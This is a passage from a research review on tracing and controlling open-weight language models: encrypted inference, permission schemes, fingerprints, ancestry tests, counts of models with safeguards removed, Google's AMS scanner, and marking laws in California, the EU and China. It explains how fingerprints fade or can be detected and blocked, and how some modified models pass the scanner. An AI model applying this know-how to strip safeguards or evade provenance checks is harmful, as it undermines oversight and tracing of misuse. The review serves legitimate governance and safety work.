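Casper and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that existing systems could handle only models with tens of millions of weights in practice. But in three other 2026 papers, researchers ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on encrypted prompts: *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues), *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues).

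| System | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Cachemir*, February | Write one token | Under 100 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues, September | Read a 128-token prompt on one processor | 366 seconds |
| *TurboFHE*, November | Read a 128-token prompt on one processor | 94.5 seconds |
| *TurboFHE*, November | Read a 128-token prompt on eight processors | 25.3 seconds |

At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

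These systems also hide the user's prompt from a server that can read the weights. To keep control of a hook in a published model, a developer would instead have to hide the weights from the user. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted values requires especially heavy computation. If the weights were encrypted, almost every multiplication would involve two encrypted values, because the intermediate values become encrypted after the first step. The new results therefore don't show that a developer could publish an encrypted model of this size for people to run.

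Encrypted prompts can make hooks harder to use, because a company that can't read its customers' text can't log it in a useful form. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a filter that, without decrypting the text, checks it for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

The encryption would be very hard to break, so an attacker would be more likely to target the developer's key or train a copy on the model's answers. People would have the encrypted file but couldn't run the model without the developer, so this would not be an open-weight release.

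### Permission for each use

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose models that anyone can download and run but that work properly only with the owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Before each use, the holder computes h(x), a code derived from the prompt x, and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key k to produce a permission:

pₓ = σ(h(x), k)

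The model's answer should be close to the original model's with a valid permission and much worse without one. Each permission works for only one prompt.

The owner could log every request for permission and refuse anyone who broke the rules. But if h(x) hides the prompt to protect privacy, the owner knows only that somebody used the model. To refuse harmful requests, the owner would have to see the prompt or trust a filter on the holder's machine.

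Anyone with a copy of the model could remove an ordinary permission check, so Cheng and colleagues want to build the check into the model's calculations. They prove that this is possible if a strong form of obfuscation exists for such models, but obfuscation is still far too slow to use in practice. They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against someone who has unlimited computing power and can get unlimited permitted answers.

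Another of their theorems concerns copying. Under simplifying assumptions, someone can train a close copy of the model once the number of permitted answers, N, reaches about:

N = C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error allowed in the copy, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. Halving ε requires four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many answers people can get, which is awkward for a model meant for wide use.

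Most of OML is still a design. Cheng and colleagues discuss disguising the check in software, which is possible now but has no proven security. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which they say often makes the calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. They thought secure hardware was unsuitable for large models because suitable graphics processors weren't available, but Asad and Grunseid's results show that this is no longer true.

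The version they built and tested, OML 1.0, uses fingerprints, which are secret prompts that draw distinctive replies. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report each use. Testers send the secret prompts to public services, and a host that answers without reporting the use loses money. OML 1.0 blocks nothing. Because it is still an open-weight release, people can run the model on private machines, where testers can't query it and the reporting rule can't be enforced. A follow-up paper, *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), proposes giving control to the community that builds a model instead of to a single owner.

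Other schemes give each authorised user a lasting key. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that needs no secure hardware and scrambles the model so that it works only with such a key. This can stop people without a key from using the model, but an authorised user has both the model and the key, and could run them with any program on an ordinary machine.

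### Stages before a full release

Casper and colleagues see split models, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption as possible steps towards a full release. A developer could also begin with a small group of testers, or let customers fine-tune a model on its servers. When offering fine-tuning, the developer would usually allow harmful training data too, to find out what people would do with the weights.

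The argument for releasing a model in stages is that a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back afterward. While users can't bypass the hook, its logs show what people ask for and how often a guard model is wrong in real use. The developer can then improve the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights. The logs will miss people who wait for the full release before trying anything harmful, and logging is no longer compulsory once the weights are public.

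Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, in which developers open a model further only after showing that it is safe enough. But they found no common standard for that decision, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A careful developer's delay achieves less if a competitor has already released something similar.

The main objection to these designs is that they lose much of what makes open weights useful. Tse and colleagues list private and offline use, adaptation to neglected languages, and research that needs direct access to a model's parameters. Secure hardware can keep a hospital's data on site, but the hospital can't retrain the model unless the approved program allows it. Outside researchers can't examine the weights to check the developer's claims, and a developer that grants access case by case can turn away researchers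 who are likely to criticize it.

These losses are easier to accept if they last only a few months and end in a full release. But users have no guarantee of that, because the developer can stop at any stage and keep the key.

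## Tracing through copies, fingerprints and hosts

Once a developer publishes a model in full, the people who run it have no need to tell the developer anything. Some evidence still becomes public, such as a suspicious text, a modified model on a download site, or a chat service whose owner won't say which model it uses. Investigators may have three different questions about it:

- Which model wrote this text? A text watermark can help, if it has survived.
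- Which model does this one descend from? A fingerprint or a comparison of weights can help.
- Whose copy leaked? The developer can only find out if the copies differ and it recorded who received each one.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

### Secret prompts with trained answers

A fingerprint is a secret behaviour or property that identifies a model or one copy of it. One common kind, which OML 1.0 also uses, is an unusual answer to a secret prompt called the key. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the developer fine-tunes the model on pairs of keys and answers, and can then test an online service for the fingerprint without seeing its weights.

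A single correct answer could be a coincidence, so developers use several keys. If an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each key with probability q, and its answers are independent, the chance that it gets at least k of n right is:

P = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys from n. With eight keys and q = 0.01, an unrelated model has about a one in 18,500 chance of giving at least three correct answers. Three correct answers are therefore convincing when a developer tests a single suspect model, but a developer who tested 10,000 unrelated models would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false match. Requiring four correct answers would cut that chance to less than 1%.

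About ten keys may be enough. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes tests with 5 to 20 keys on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Performance improved quickly up to 10 keys and then levelled off.

A developer needs far more keys for repeated tests than for a single one. The company running a suspect service sees every prompt, so it could learn the keys and block them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* therefore assumes that, in the worst case, a key is useless after one test. At eight keys per test, 100 keys would last 12 tests and 10,000 keys would last 1,250. The paper's method can add about 100 times as many fingerprints as earlier methods with little harm to the model.

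### How well fingerprints survive

A fingerprint doesn't have to survive intact. If a modified model still answers five of eight keys correctly, coincidence remains a very unlikely explanation.

In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fingerprint and a watermark would survive merging a protected Llama 2 assistant with a mathematics model. The watermark makes the model produce a set message when it runs at full precision. Before merging, they recovered the watermark 98% of the time and the fingerprint every time. In the merged models that still performed well, the rate fell below 50% for the watermark but stayed above 50% for the fingerprint.

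Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced that fingerprint in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* and found that it survived several kinds of fine-tuning. Later tests gave conflicting results on its durability. *DNF* (2026) reports that it still worked 100% of the time after two more rounds of fine-tuning and survived merges fairly well. *KinGuard* (2026) reports unreliable results after fine-tuning, and that merging a Llama 2 model with the mathematics model from Cong and colleagues' test quickly erased the fingerprint. The tests used different models and training data, and possibly different versions of the method, so a developer can't assume that a published survival rate will apply to its own model.

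Other designs have similarly uneven results. *KinGuard* teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of isolated pairs, and its fingerprint stayed near 100% in every merge tested. The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) resists merging but fades as fine-tuning accumulates. The one in *CTCC* (2025) mostly survived fine-tuning but fell to 41% in one case. With 20 keys, 41% would still mean about eight correct answers, which is strong evidence. A scheme that *DNF* tested for comparison fell to 0% after fine-tuning.

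Durable keys are often easier to spot. *DNF* attributes the durability of Xu and colleagues' fingerprint to its rare tokens, which have little to do with the model's ordinary tasks. But those tokens also make the keys look unusual. *ForgetMark* reports a perplexity of 1,048 for the keys of one version of that fingerprint and 26 for its own keys, as measured by a Llama 3 model. A company that screened out odd prompts could block the more unusual keys without knowing what they were for.

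Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, avoid separate keys by giving the model a private vocabulary. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before it calculates anything. The developer makes a second, secret list for every token and trains the model to understand both:

L = L_native + L_private

L_native is the ordinary training loss, and L_private is the loss on the same text written with the secret numbers. The model uses the same abilities for both versions of the text, so fine-tuning that preserves those abilities should also preserve the fingerprint. In a test on classifying film reviews, the fingerprint worked 100% of the time, with 20 special examples as keys. But to check for the fingerprint, the developer has to feed numbers directly into the suspect model. This is easy with a downloaded file, but ordinary chat services accept only text.

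A fingerprint match doesn't always identify the original developer. Xu and colleagues added three fingerprints to one model in turn, as different organisations might, and could still read all three. A company could therefore add its fingerprint to someone else's model and claim to have developed it. To settle a dispute, the real developer might need dated records or an earlier copy that lacks the rival's fingerprint.

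### Marking each licensee's copy

A developer that shares a model with a few customers can put a different set of fingerprints in each copy. Five fingerprints, each present or absent, can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 customers. If a copy appears online, the developer tries all five keys and looks up the pattern in its records. Real schemes need spare fingerprints, because the person who leaks the model may fine-tune it first, which can erase some of them.

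Customers can weaken the marks by comparing their copies. Any difference between the copies may reveal a fingerprint, and the customers can then try to suppress whatever their copies don't share. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* includes a defence against such collusion.

Suppose a developer defends against collusion by making 80 fingerprints and giving each customer a random half of them. Two colluding customers will share about 20, which they can't find by comparing their copies. An innocent customer has about a one in a million chance of having all 20. Three colluding customers would share about 10, and an innocent customer would have a one in 1,024 chance of having them all. Four would share only about five, and about three of 100 other customers would match by accident. The developer would then need more fingerprints to avoid accusing the wrong company.

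None of this works for an anonymous public download, because everyone normally gets the same file and the site may not know who they are. Even if the site gave each registered user a separately fingerprinted copy, one of them could repost theirs, and every download of that repost would carry the original user's fingerprint. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, notes that copies reposted on Hugging Face don't always require the login that the original developer asks for, so people can use them to avoid download tracking.

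### The Mistral leak

In January 2024 a user posted an unannounced model with about 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that people noticed the model used Mistral's prompt format and performed unusually well. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He called the copy "quantised (and watermarked)".

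Mensch's statement doesn't prove that marked copies can catch a leaker, though the case is sometimes taken as proof. He didn't say what kind of watermark it was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had helped Mistral find the source. Mistral could also have identified the source from its list of early customers or by asking them.

Tracing the leak didn't stop the model from spreading. By the time Mensch spoke, someone had already converted it back to a higher-precision format, which made it easier to fine-tune. Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

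### Inferring ancestry from weights

Two models may be related even if neither developer planned a way to test for it. A site can check whether two model files are identical by computing a short code, or hash, from each. But Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, points out that these codes fail after harmless changes such as quantisation. A more useful test has to recognise a related model even after its weights have changed.

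*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models were trained from separate sets of random starting weights. The main test relies on the fact that shuffling a network's internal units, along with their weights, doesn't change its output. If the two models were trained independently, unit 12 in one has no special connection to unit 12 in the other, so shuffling the first model's units shouldn't make the pair any less similar. If one model descends from the other, their units match much better in the original order than in a shuffled one.

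The program makes T shuffled copies and counts how many, m, are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. The p-value is:

p = (1 + m) / (1 + T)

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 0.01. Two independent models would give a p-value that low only 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. The test still worked after long fine-tuning.

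Someone could also shuffle a model's units to hide its origin, so Zhu and colleagues developed another test that matches units by how they respond to text. Unlike the earlier test, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but it works on disguised models and models with different architectures, and can show which parts are related. It identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

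These tests show that two models are related but not which came first. They also require the weights, so they can't be used on a model behind a chat service unless its owner cooperates.

Casper and colleagues note that existing methods mostly assume each model has one parent, so they don't handle merges well, and that they struggle with models trained to imitate another model's output. Mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. A site could save effort by comparing each new upload only with the most popular base models.

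Developers seem to make little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. Some developers may use fingerprints without saying so, since a fingerprint is easier to protect if nobody knows about it.

### Companies that run models for customers

Suppose a watermark suggests that a certain open-weight model produced a set of fraudulent emails. The model's developer could ask the companies that host it to search their logs for the same text, and a match would lead to a customer's account. This would work only if the hosts agreed and still had the text. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days couldn't help trace an older fraud.

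Until recently, few hosts offered models without safeguards. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts' models, in October 2025, only one of its 529 models lacked safeguards. Since then, some companies have begun to advertise such models. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a new service that offers modified open-weight models through a website and a programming interface, with security testing among its intended uses. The company's site advertises audit tools for customers and "zero retention by default". Investigators might still find account or payment records there, but probably not the text the models generated.

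10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes another company that commissioned such a model and sells access to it. Other people posted 73 repackaged copies of the model on Hugging Face, so customers who didn't want the company to see their prompts could run it at home.

### How many modified models are public

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Estimates of the number vary because researchers search in different ways. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords, including "roleplay", which also turns up models made mainly for fiction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from a small set of known examples and followed links between models and training data. 10a Labs used searches and an AI classifier, and also counted repackaged copies and training datasets. In *Hugging Face appears to be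 hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) gives the number of models with tags that indicate removed safeguards.

| Source | Period | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 repositories |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | More than 11,000 models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 repositories |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 models |

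The lower figure for July 2026 covers only tagged models, so it doesn't show that the number fell. The trend is clearer in figures from WYSU (2026), a public radio station, which reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models changed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of these modified models on unsafe requests. They complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones.

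It is harder to tell how many people use them. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one removal tool said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. But one person may download the same model many times, for example each time they rent a new machine, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user.

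### Why takedowns leave copies behind

10a Labs found 3,471 repositories holding original modified models and 8,164 holding repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Most copies were in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Removing an original leaves its copies available, often on other accounts or sites.

Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so a site could reach far more models by acting against those accounts than by pursuing the 1,055 or more people who made the originals. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of those models still circulate. Another repackages more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so removing it from Hugging Face would deprive many people of useful models.

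The classifier behind these figures ran only once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The finding that a few accounts host many copies is less likely to be wrong.

Copies also move between sites. When Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, its users saved copies and uploaded them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this as an organised effort to archive the models before Civitai deleted them.

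### Hugging Face's policy and enforcement

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it doesn't clearly ban removing a model's safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, people must take steps against certain kinds of misuse before uploading anything, and the company can remove content and suspend accounts.

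Stokel-Walker found that enforcement was inconsistent. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models advertised for the same purpose stayed up, as did another modified version of GLM-5.3 from the same maker. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why.

Supporters of removing such models argue that it keeps them from people who couldn't modify a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards, but considers it different to offer the modified model to everyone. Defenders of the models reply that answering every question doesn't make a model a weapon, and that security researchers have legitimate uses for such models. A takedown won't stop someone who already has a copy,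 so its value depends on how many casual users give up when the easiest source disappears.

Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects downloaders from viruses but doesn't test what the model will write.

### Google's AMS scanner

A site that wanted to find modified models itself couldn't rely on tags, because uploaders choose them. In April 2026 Google released a free tool for this, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS). Google suggests that sites use it to screen models when people upload or download them (*Introducing AMS*, 2026).

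AMS looks at how a model represents harmful and harmless requests internally. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety concepts. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device and the other how to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the model's internal values at the end of each prompt and finds the direction that leads from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. It then measures how far apart the two groups are along that direction:

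separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 9 and 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and gets a critical rating below 2.

A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre processor because the model doesn't write answers. Quantising one Llama model changed its scores by at most 4.4%, so the scanner may also work on repackaged copies.

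The scanner is fast but not very accurate. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tested it on 14 models, judging each one by thresholds set from the other 13. It classified 10 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. Individual scores are also uncertain, since the margin of error included the pass mark in 26 of 42 measurements.

Two of the four errors may come from the labels. An official Mistral assistant got a critical rating, but it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so the warning was useful. A modified Llama model got a harsher rating than its label called for, and it complied with 93%. The other two errors were real misses, because both models passed even though one complied with every harmful request and the other with 97%.

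For cases like these, AMS can compare a model with a trusted copy of the original. The model fails if the similarity between their directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this catches one of the two missed models, a modified version of Google's Gemma. But at the layer where the original Gemma's separation was strongest, the modified version was within both limits, with a similarity of 0.83 and a change in separation of about 15%. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers.

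Neither check detects the other model. Its maker apparently trained it to comply with harmful requests while barely changing how it internally distinguishes them from harmless ones. Messenger concludes that finding such models may require testing their answers or examining their final layers.

AMS also can't distinguish a model that lost its safeguards from one that never had any. The two base models in the test got critical ratings because they had no safety training. Since AMS measures safety training, a model could pass after losing its watermark or flag token.

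### Copies that nobody uploads

A hosting site can scan only the files uploaded to it. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models and GitHub for programs that use them. It notes that this search leaves out private repositories, direct downloads, models that people run themselves, and Chinese sites such as ModelScope and Gitee.

Someone who downloads a popular model, removes its safeguards at home and never shares the result therefore won't appear in any of these counts. Nobody can send fingerprint keys to the model or compare its weights with the original, and no host has a log. The download looks like millions of others. Investigators have only the text that the person sends or publishes, and if its watermark is gone, they may be unable to connect the text to a model.

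## What laws and licences require of open models

California, the European Union and China all require companies to mark AI-generated content. These laws come closest to requiring a built-in hook, but the marks don't show whether the content is harmful. The laws also apply mainly to people and companies that offer AI to the public, so they have little effect on someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

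### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Developers of text-only models therefore have nothing to mark, but those whose models also make pictures or speech must add a "latent disclosure", hidden information that software can read.

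The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. It required a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had removed the disclosure from the model.

That rule lasted less than two months. On 30 September 2026 California enacted an amending bill, SB 1000, which took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill analysis *SB 1000* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation as the problems lawmakers had in mind.

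CalMatters (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The million-user threshold is gone, so the Act now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The hidden disclosure must give:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

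The provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures.

The list doesn't include the prompt or the user's name, so the disclosure is not a log. Only a company that runs the model on its own server could find the customer by matching the identifier with its records.

The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. The Build's *SB 1000*, a commentary on an August draft, argues that no disclosure can meet this standard in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove it. Either the words "technically feasible" exempt open-weight developers, or publishing such a model in California is illegal. The enacted version has the same wording and doesn't settle the question.

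From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to sites of any size that offer weights or source code for download. They must not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures. This rule shouldn't affect text-only models, since the Act doesn't require any disclosure in text.

Breaking the Act costs $5,000 per violation, and for a provider each day counts as a separate violation.

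### What happens when a licensee strips the disclosure

Suppose Ana's company publishes an open-weight image model that adds the disclosure. Ben downloads it, removes the disclosure and uploads the modified weights to a public site. Under the amended Act, events could go as follows:

1. When Ana's company licenses the model, it has to tell licensees about their duties under the Act. It doesn't have to monitor them, so it need do nothing more unless it learns about Ben's copy.
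2. If the company learns about the copy and can identify Ben, it has 72 hours to end his licence or send him a notice.
3. If Ben gets a notice, he has 96 hours to restore the disclosure or stop using and sharing the model. He also has to tell the company which he did.
4. If Ben doesn't reply, or says that he has done neither, the company must report him to California's Attorney General. If everyone uses all the time allowed, this happens about a week after the company found the copy.
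5. From 2027 the site has to stop offering Ben's copy once it knows that the disclosure is missing.

The 96-hour deadline depends on the notice. If the company ends Ben's licence without sending one, the Act doesn't clearly require him to report back, and the company may have to enforce the licence itself.

Ben probably also counts as a provider, because he produced a system that people in California can download. If so, he would have to include the disclosure even if nobody sent him a notice. The penalty could reach $150,000 if he left his copy up for 30 days.

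If Ben is anonymous, the company doesn't have to act, because its duty covers only an "identifiable" licensee. Only the site could then do anything about his copy, but the Act doesn't require the site to test models, and the available tests miss some altered ones.

It also doesn't help with copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who saved Ben's version can keep making unmarked pictures at home, and the Act requires nothing of them because they don't offer the model to the public. If they upload it again under another name, the process has to start over with a new person.

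### The dispute over revoking licences

Earlier drafts of SB 1000 would have kept the duty to revoke licences and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In June 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing this. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on shared work without fear of losing the right to use it. They also considered revocation unnecessary because the Act already covered developers who modify and deploy a system.

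Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how these licences work and that the AI systems in question weren't free software anyway. A letter that the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) published cites the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software licence that already provides for conflicts with other laws. Under the GPL, anyone who can't obey both the licence and another legal duty may not distribute the software at all.

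The enacted text avoids much of this conflict by letting the developer send a notice instead of ending the licence. A developer that used Apache 2.0, a common licence whose grant can't be revoked, can send the notice. Ben still has to fix or withdraw his copy because the Act requires it, even though the licence doesn't, and an irrevocable licence doesn't exempt anyone from state law.

### What the EU requires for text

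Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The signatories include Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models.

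The final Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Most images, video and audio also need a second mark in the file's metadata, but plain text can't carry metadata.

The Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July, exclude several kinds of output from the marking requirement, including source code, translations and short outputs, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A company's system could therefore write malicious code or a 150-token phishing email without the company having to mark either.

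The final version of the EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice lets companies choose whether to use logging and fingerprinting, which the first draft required "where necessary". Logging here means recording each piece of content that the system generates, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Fingerprinting means computing a short code from each output, which the company can later compare with a suspect text. This is different from a fingerprint that identifies a model.

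The Code also requires marks to withstand paraphrasing and deliberate removal attempts. This standard is hard for a watermark in the weights to meet, since fine-tuning or rewriting can erase it. Garina notes that no common benchmarks exist yet, so companies will at first rely on their own tests.

Companies must also offer a free detection tool, which could make weight watermarks easier to remove because someone who modifies a watermarked model could use it to check whether the mark is gone. California's Act requires a similar tool for images, video and audio, but lets the provider limit access to prevent malicious use. PLMJ's *Informative Note* reports that the EU Code classes watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods.

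### Open-weight models under the EU rules

According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, which is close to a built-in hook. The draft also recommended that terms of service forbid people to remove watermarks.

In *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), the human rights organisation WITNESS urged the drafters to keep the measure on open-weight models. It warned that without the measure, individuals could use open weights informally and no one in the chain would have a duty to mark the output.

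The final Code is weaker on this point. Freshfields reports that the drafters softened the requirements for model-level marks. GitHub says the Code accepts documentation that tells downstream users about best practices, but it had reason to emphasise this reading because it was using the Code to argue for lighter rules in California.

According to Reed Smith, the guidelines apply Article 50 to complete open-source AI systems but not to separate components, such as models. A developer that publishes only weights therefore seems to have no duty to mark the model's output. A company that uses those weights to build a public chatbot does have that duty, because the chatbot is a complete system.

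The company can rely on a watermark that the model's developer put in the weights, but it is still responsible for complying, according to Wilson Sonsini. If the company fine-tunes the model and this weakens the watermark, it has to mark the text another way, such as by adding a watermark during sampling.

Model developers can also sign the Code voluntarily, even if Article 50 doesn't bind them. Signing might encourage them to release models with a watermark, but it creates no duty for anyone else who downloads the weights.

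Someone who uses a model privately is mostly outside these rules. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, but excludes personal, non-professional use. A separate part of Article 50 requires deployers to label deepfakes and some published text about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Professional fraudsters don't qualify for the personal-use exception, but they are unlikely to comply with the labelling requirement.

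The marking duty now applies to old and new systems. Systems that entered the market after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example through a shared service, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

### China's labels and logs

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to online services that generate text, images, audio or video. They require a visible label, such as a notice at the start or end of a text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

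A service may provide content without the visible label at a user's request if its terms make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The service must keep a log of who received such content for at least six months, whether or not the content is harmful.

An earlier regulation, from 2023, comes closer to requiring reports of harm. A company that offers generative AI to the public in China must act against any customer it finds using the service for something illegal, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

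Neither set of rules requires developers to build labelling or logging into the weights. The service's software adds them, so a person who runs a Chinese open-weight model on a private machine can generate text without either.

In China, users must declare AI-generated content when they post it online, and platforms must check files for hidden labels. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or providing tools to do so. But text copied from a private program has no metadata to check, so the platform must rely on the user to declare it or on other signs that AI wrote it.

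### What a licence can forbid

A developer can also write its own rules into the model's licence. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. Meta's licence for Llama 4 includes a list of forbidden uses and bans people from intentionally removing safety measures. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it.

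Stable Diffusion came with an OpenRAIL licence, which listed forbidden uses and required anyone who shared the model to pass on the same restrictions. The licence also gave the licensor the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right had no practical effect on most private machines.

A licensor that discovers a breach can write to the user, ask a hosting site to remove the copy, or sue. To sue, it has to find the user and pay for the case. It may not be able to rely on copyright, because the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. Without copyright, the licensor may have only a contract claim, which is hard to bring against someone who got the model from a repost and never agreed to the licence.

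These licence terms work best against companies, which are easy to identify and find, have something to lose, and may have customers who ask to see their licences. A person who wants to write scams at home has little reason to worry about losing permission to use a model.

Critics also object that a model with such terms isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, which forbids licences from restricting the fields in which people use a program. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A licence that bans using a model for harassment doesn't meet this requirement, however reasonable the ban is.

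Supporters of use restrictions reply that a powerful model can do more harm than most software, and that a developer should be able to refuse permission for the worst uses. A developer who does this can give up the name "open source" and still let people download, study and change the weights. On the practical side, critics worry that every developer may write a different list of restrictions. Someone who merges three models might have to follow three sets of rules, some of them vague, and could lose the right to use the merged model by breaking any one of them.

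An open-source licence can end after a breach. The GPL, for example, ends for anyone who distributes the software without following its conditions, which include sharing the source code, but it lets people run the software for any purpose. A term requiring people to keep a watermark would be harder to accept as open source, because it would restrict how they could change the model.

### Whether partial compliance is worth having

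None of these laws or licences can ensure that all AI-generated text is marked, but marking most of it could still be useful. Suppose half of 1,000 posts on a website are AI-written, 90% of those come from watermarked systems, and a detector catches 90% of the watermarked posts with no false alarms. The site could label 405 of the 500 AI-written posts. About 16% of the 595 unlabelled posts would still be AI-written, compared with 50% of all the posts. Readers would learn something from the labels, as long as they didn't treat a missing label as proof that a person wrote the post.

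The figures look much worse for deliberate misuse. If only 20% of fraudulent posts came from watermarked systems, the detector would catch 18% of all fraudulent posts. Fraudsters have a reason to choose unmarked models, and a law that requires watermarks in everyone else's text may give them another.

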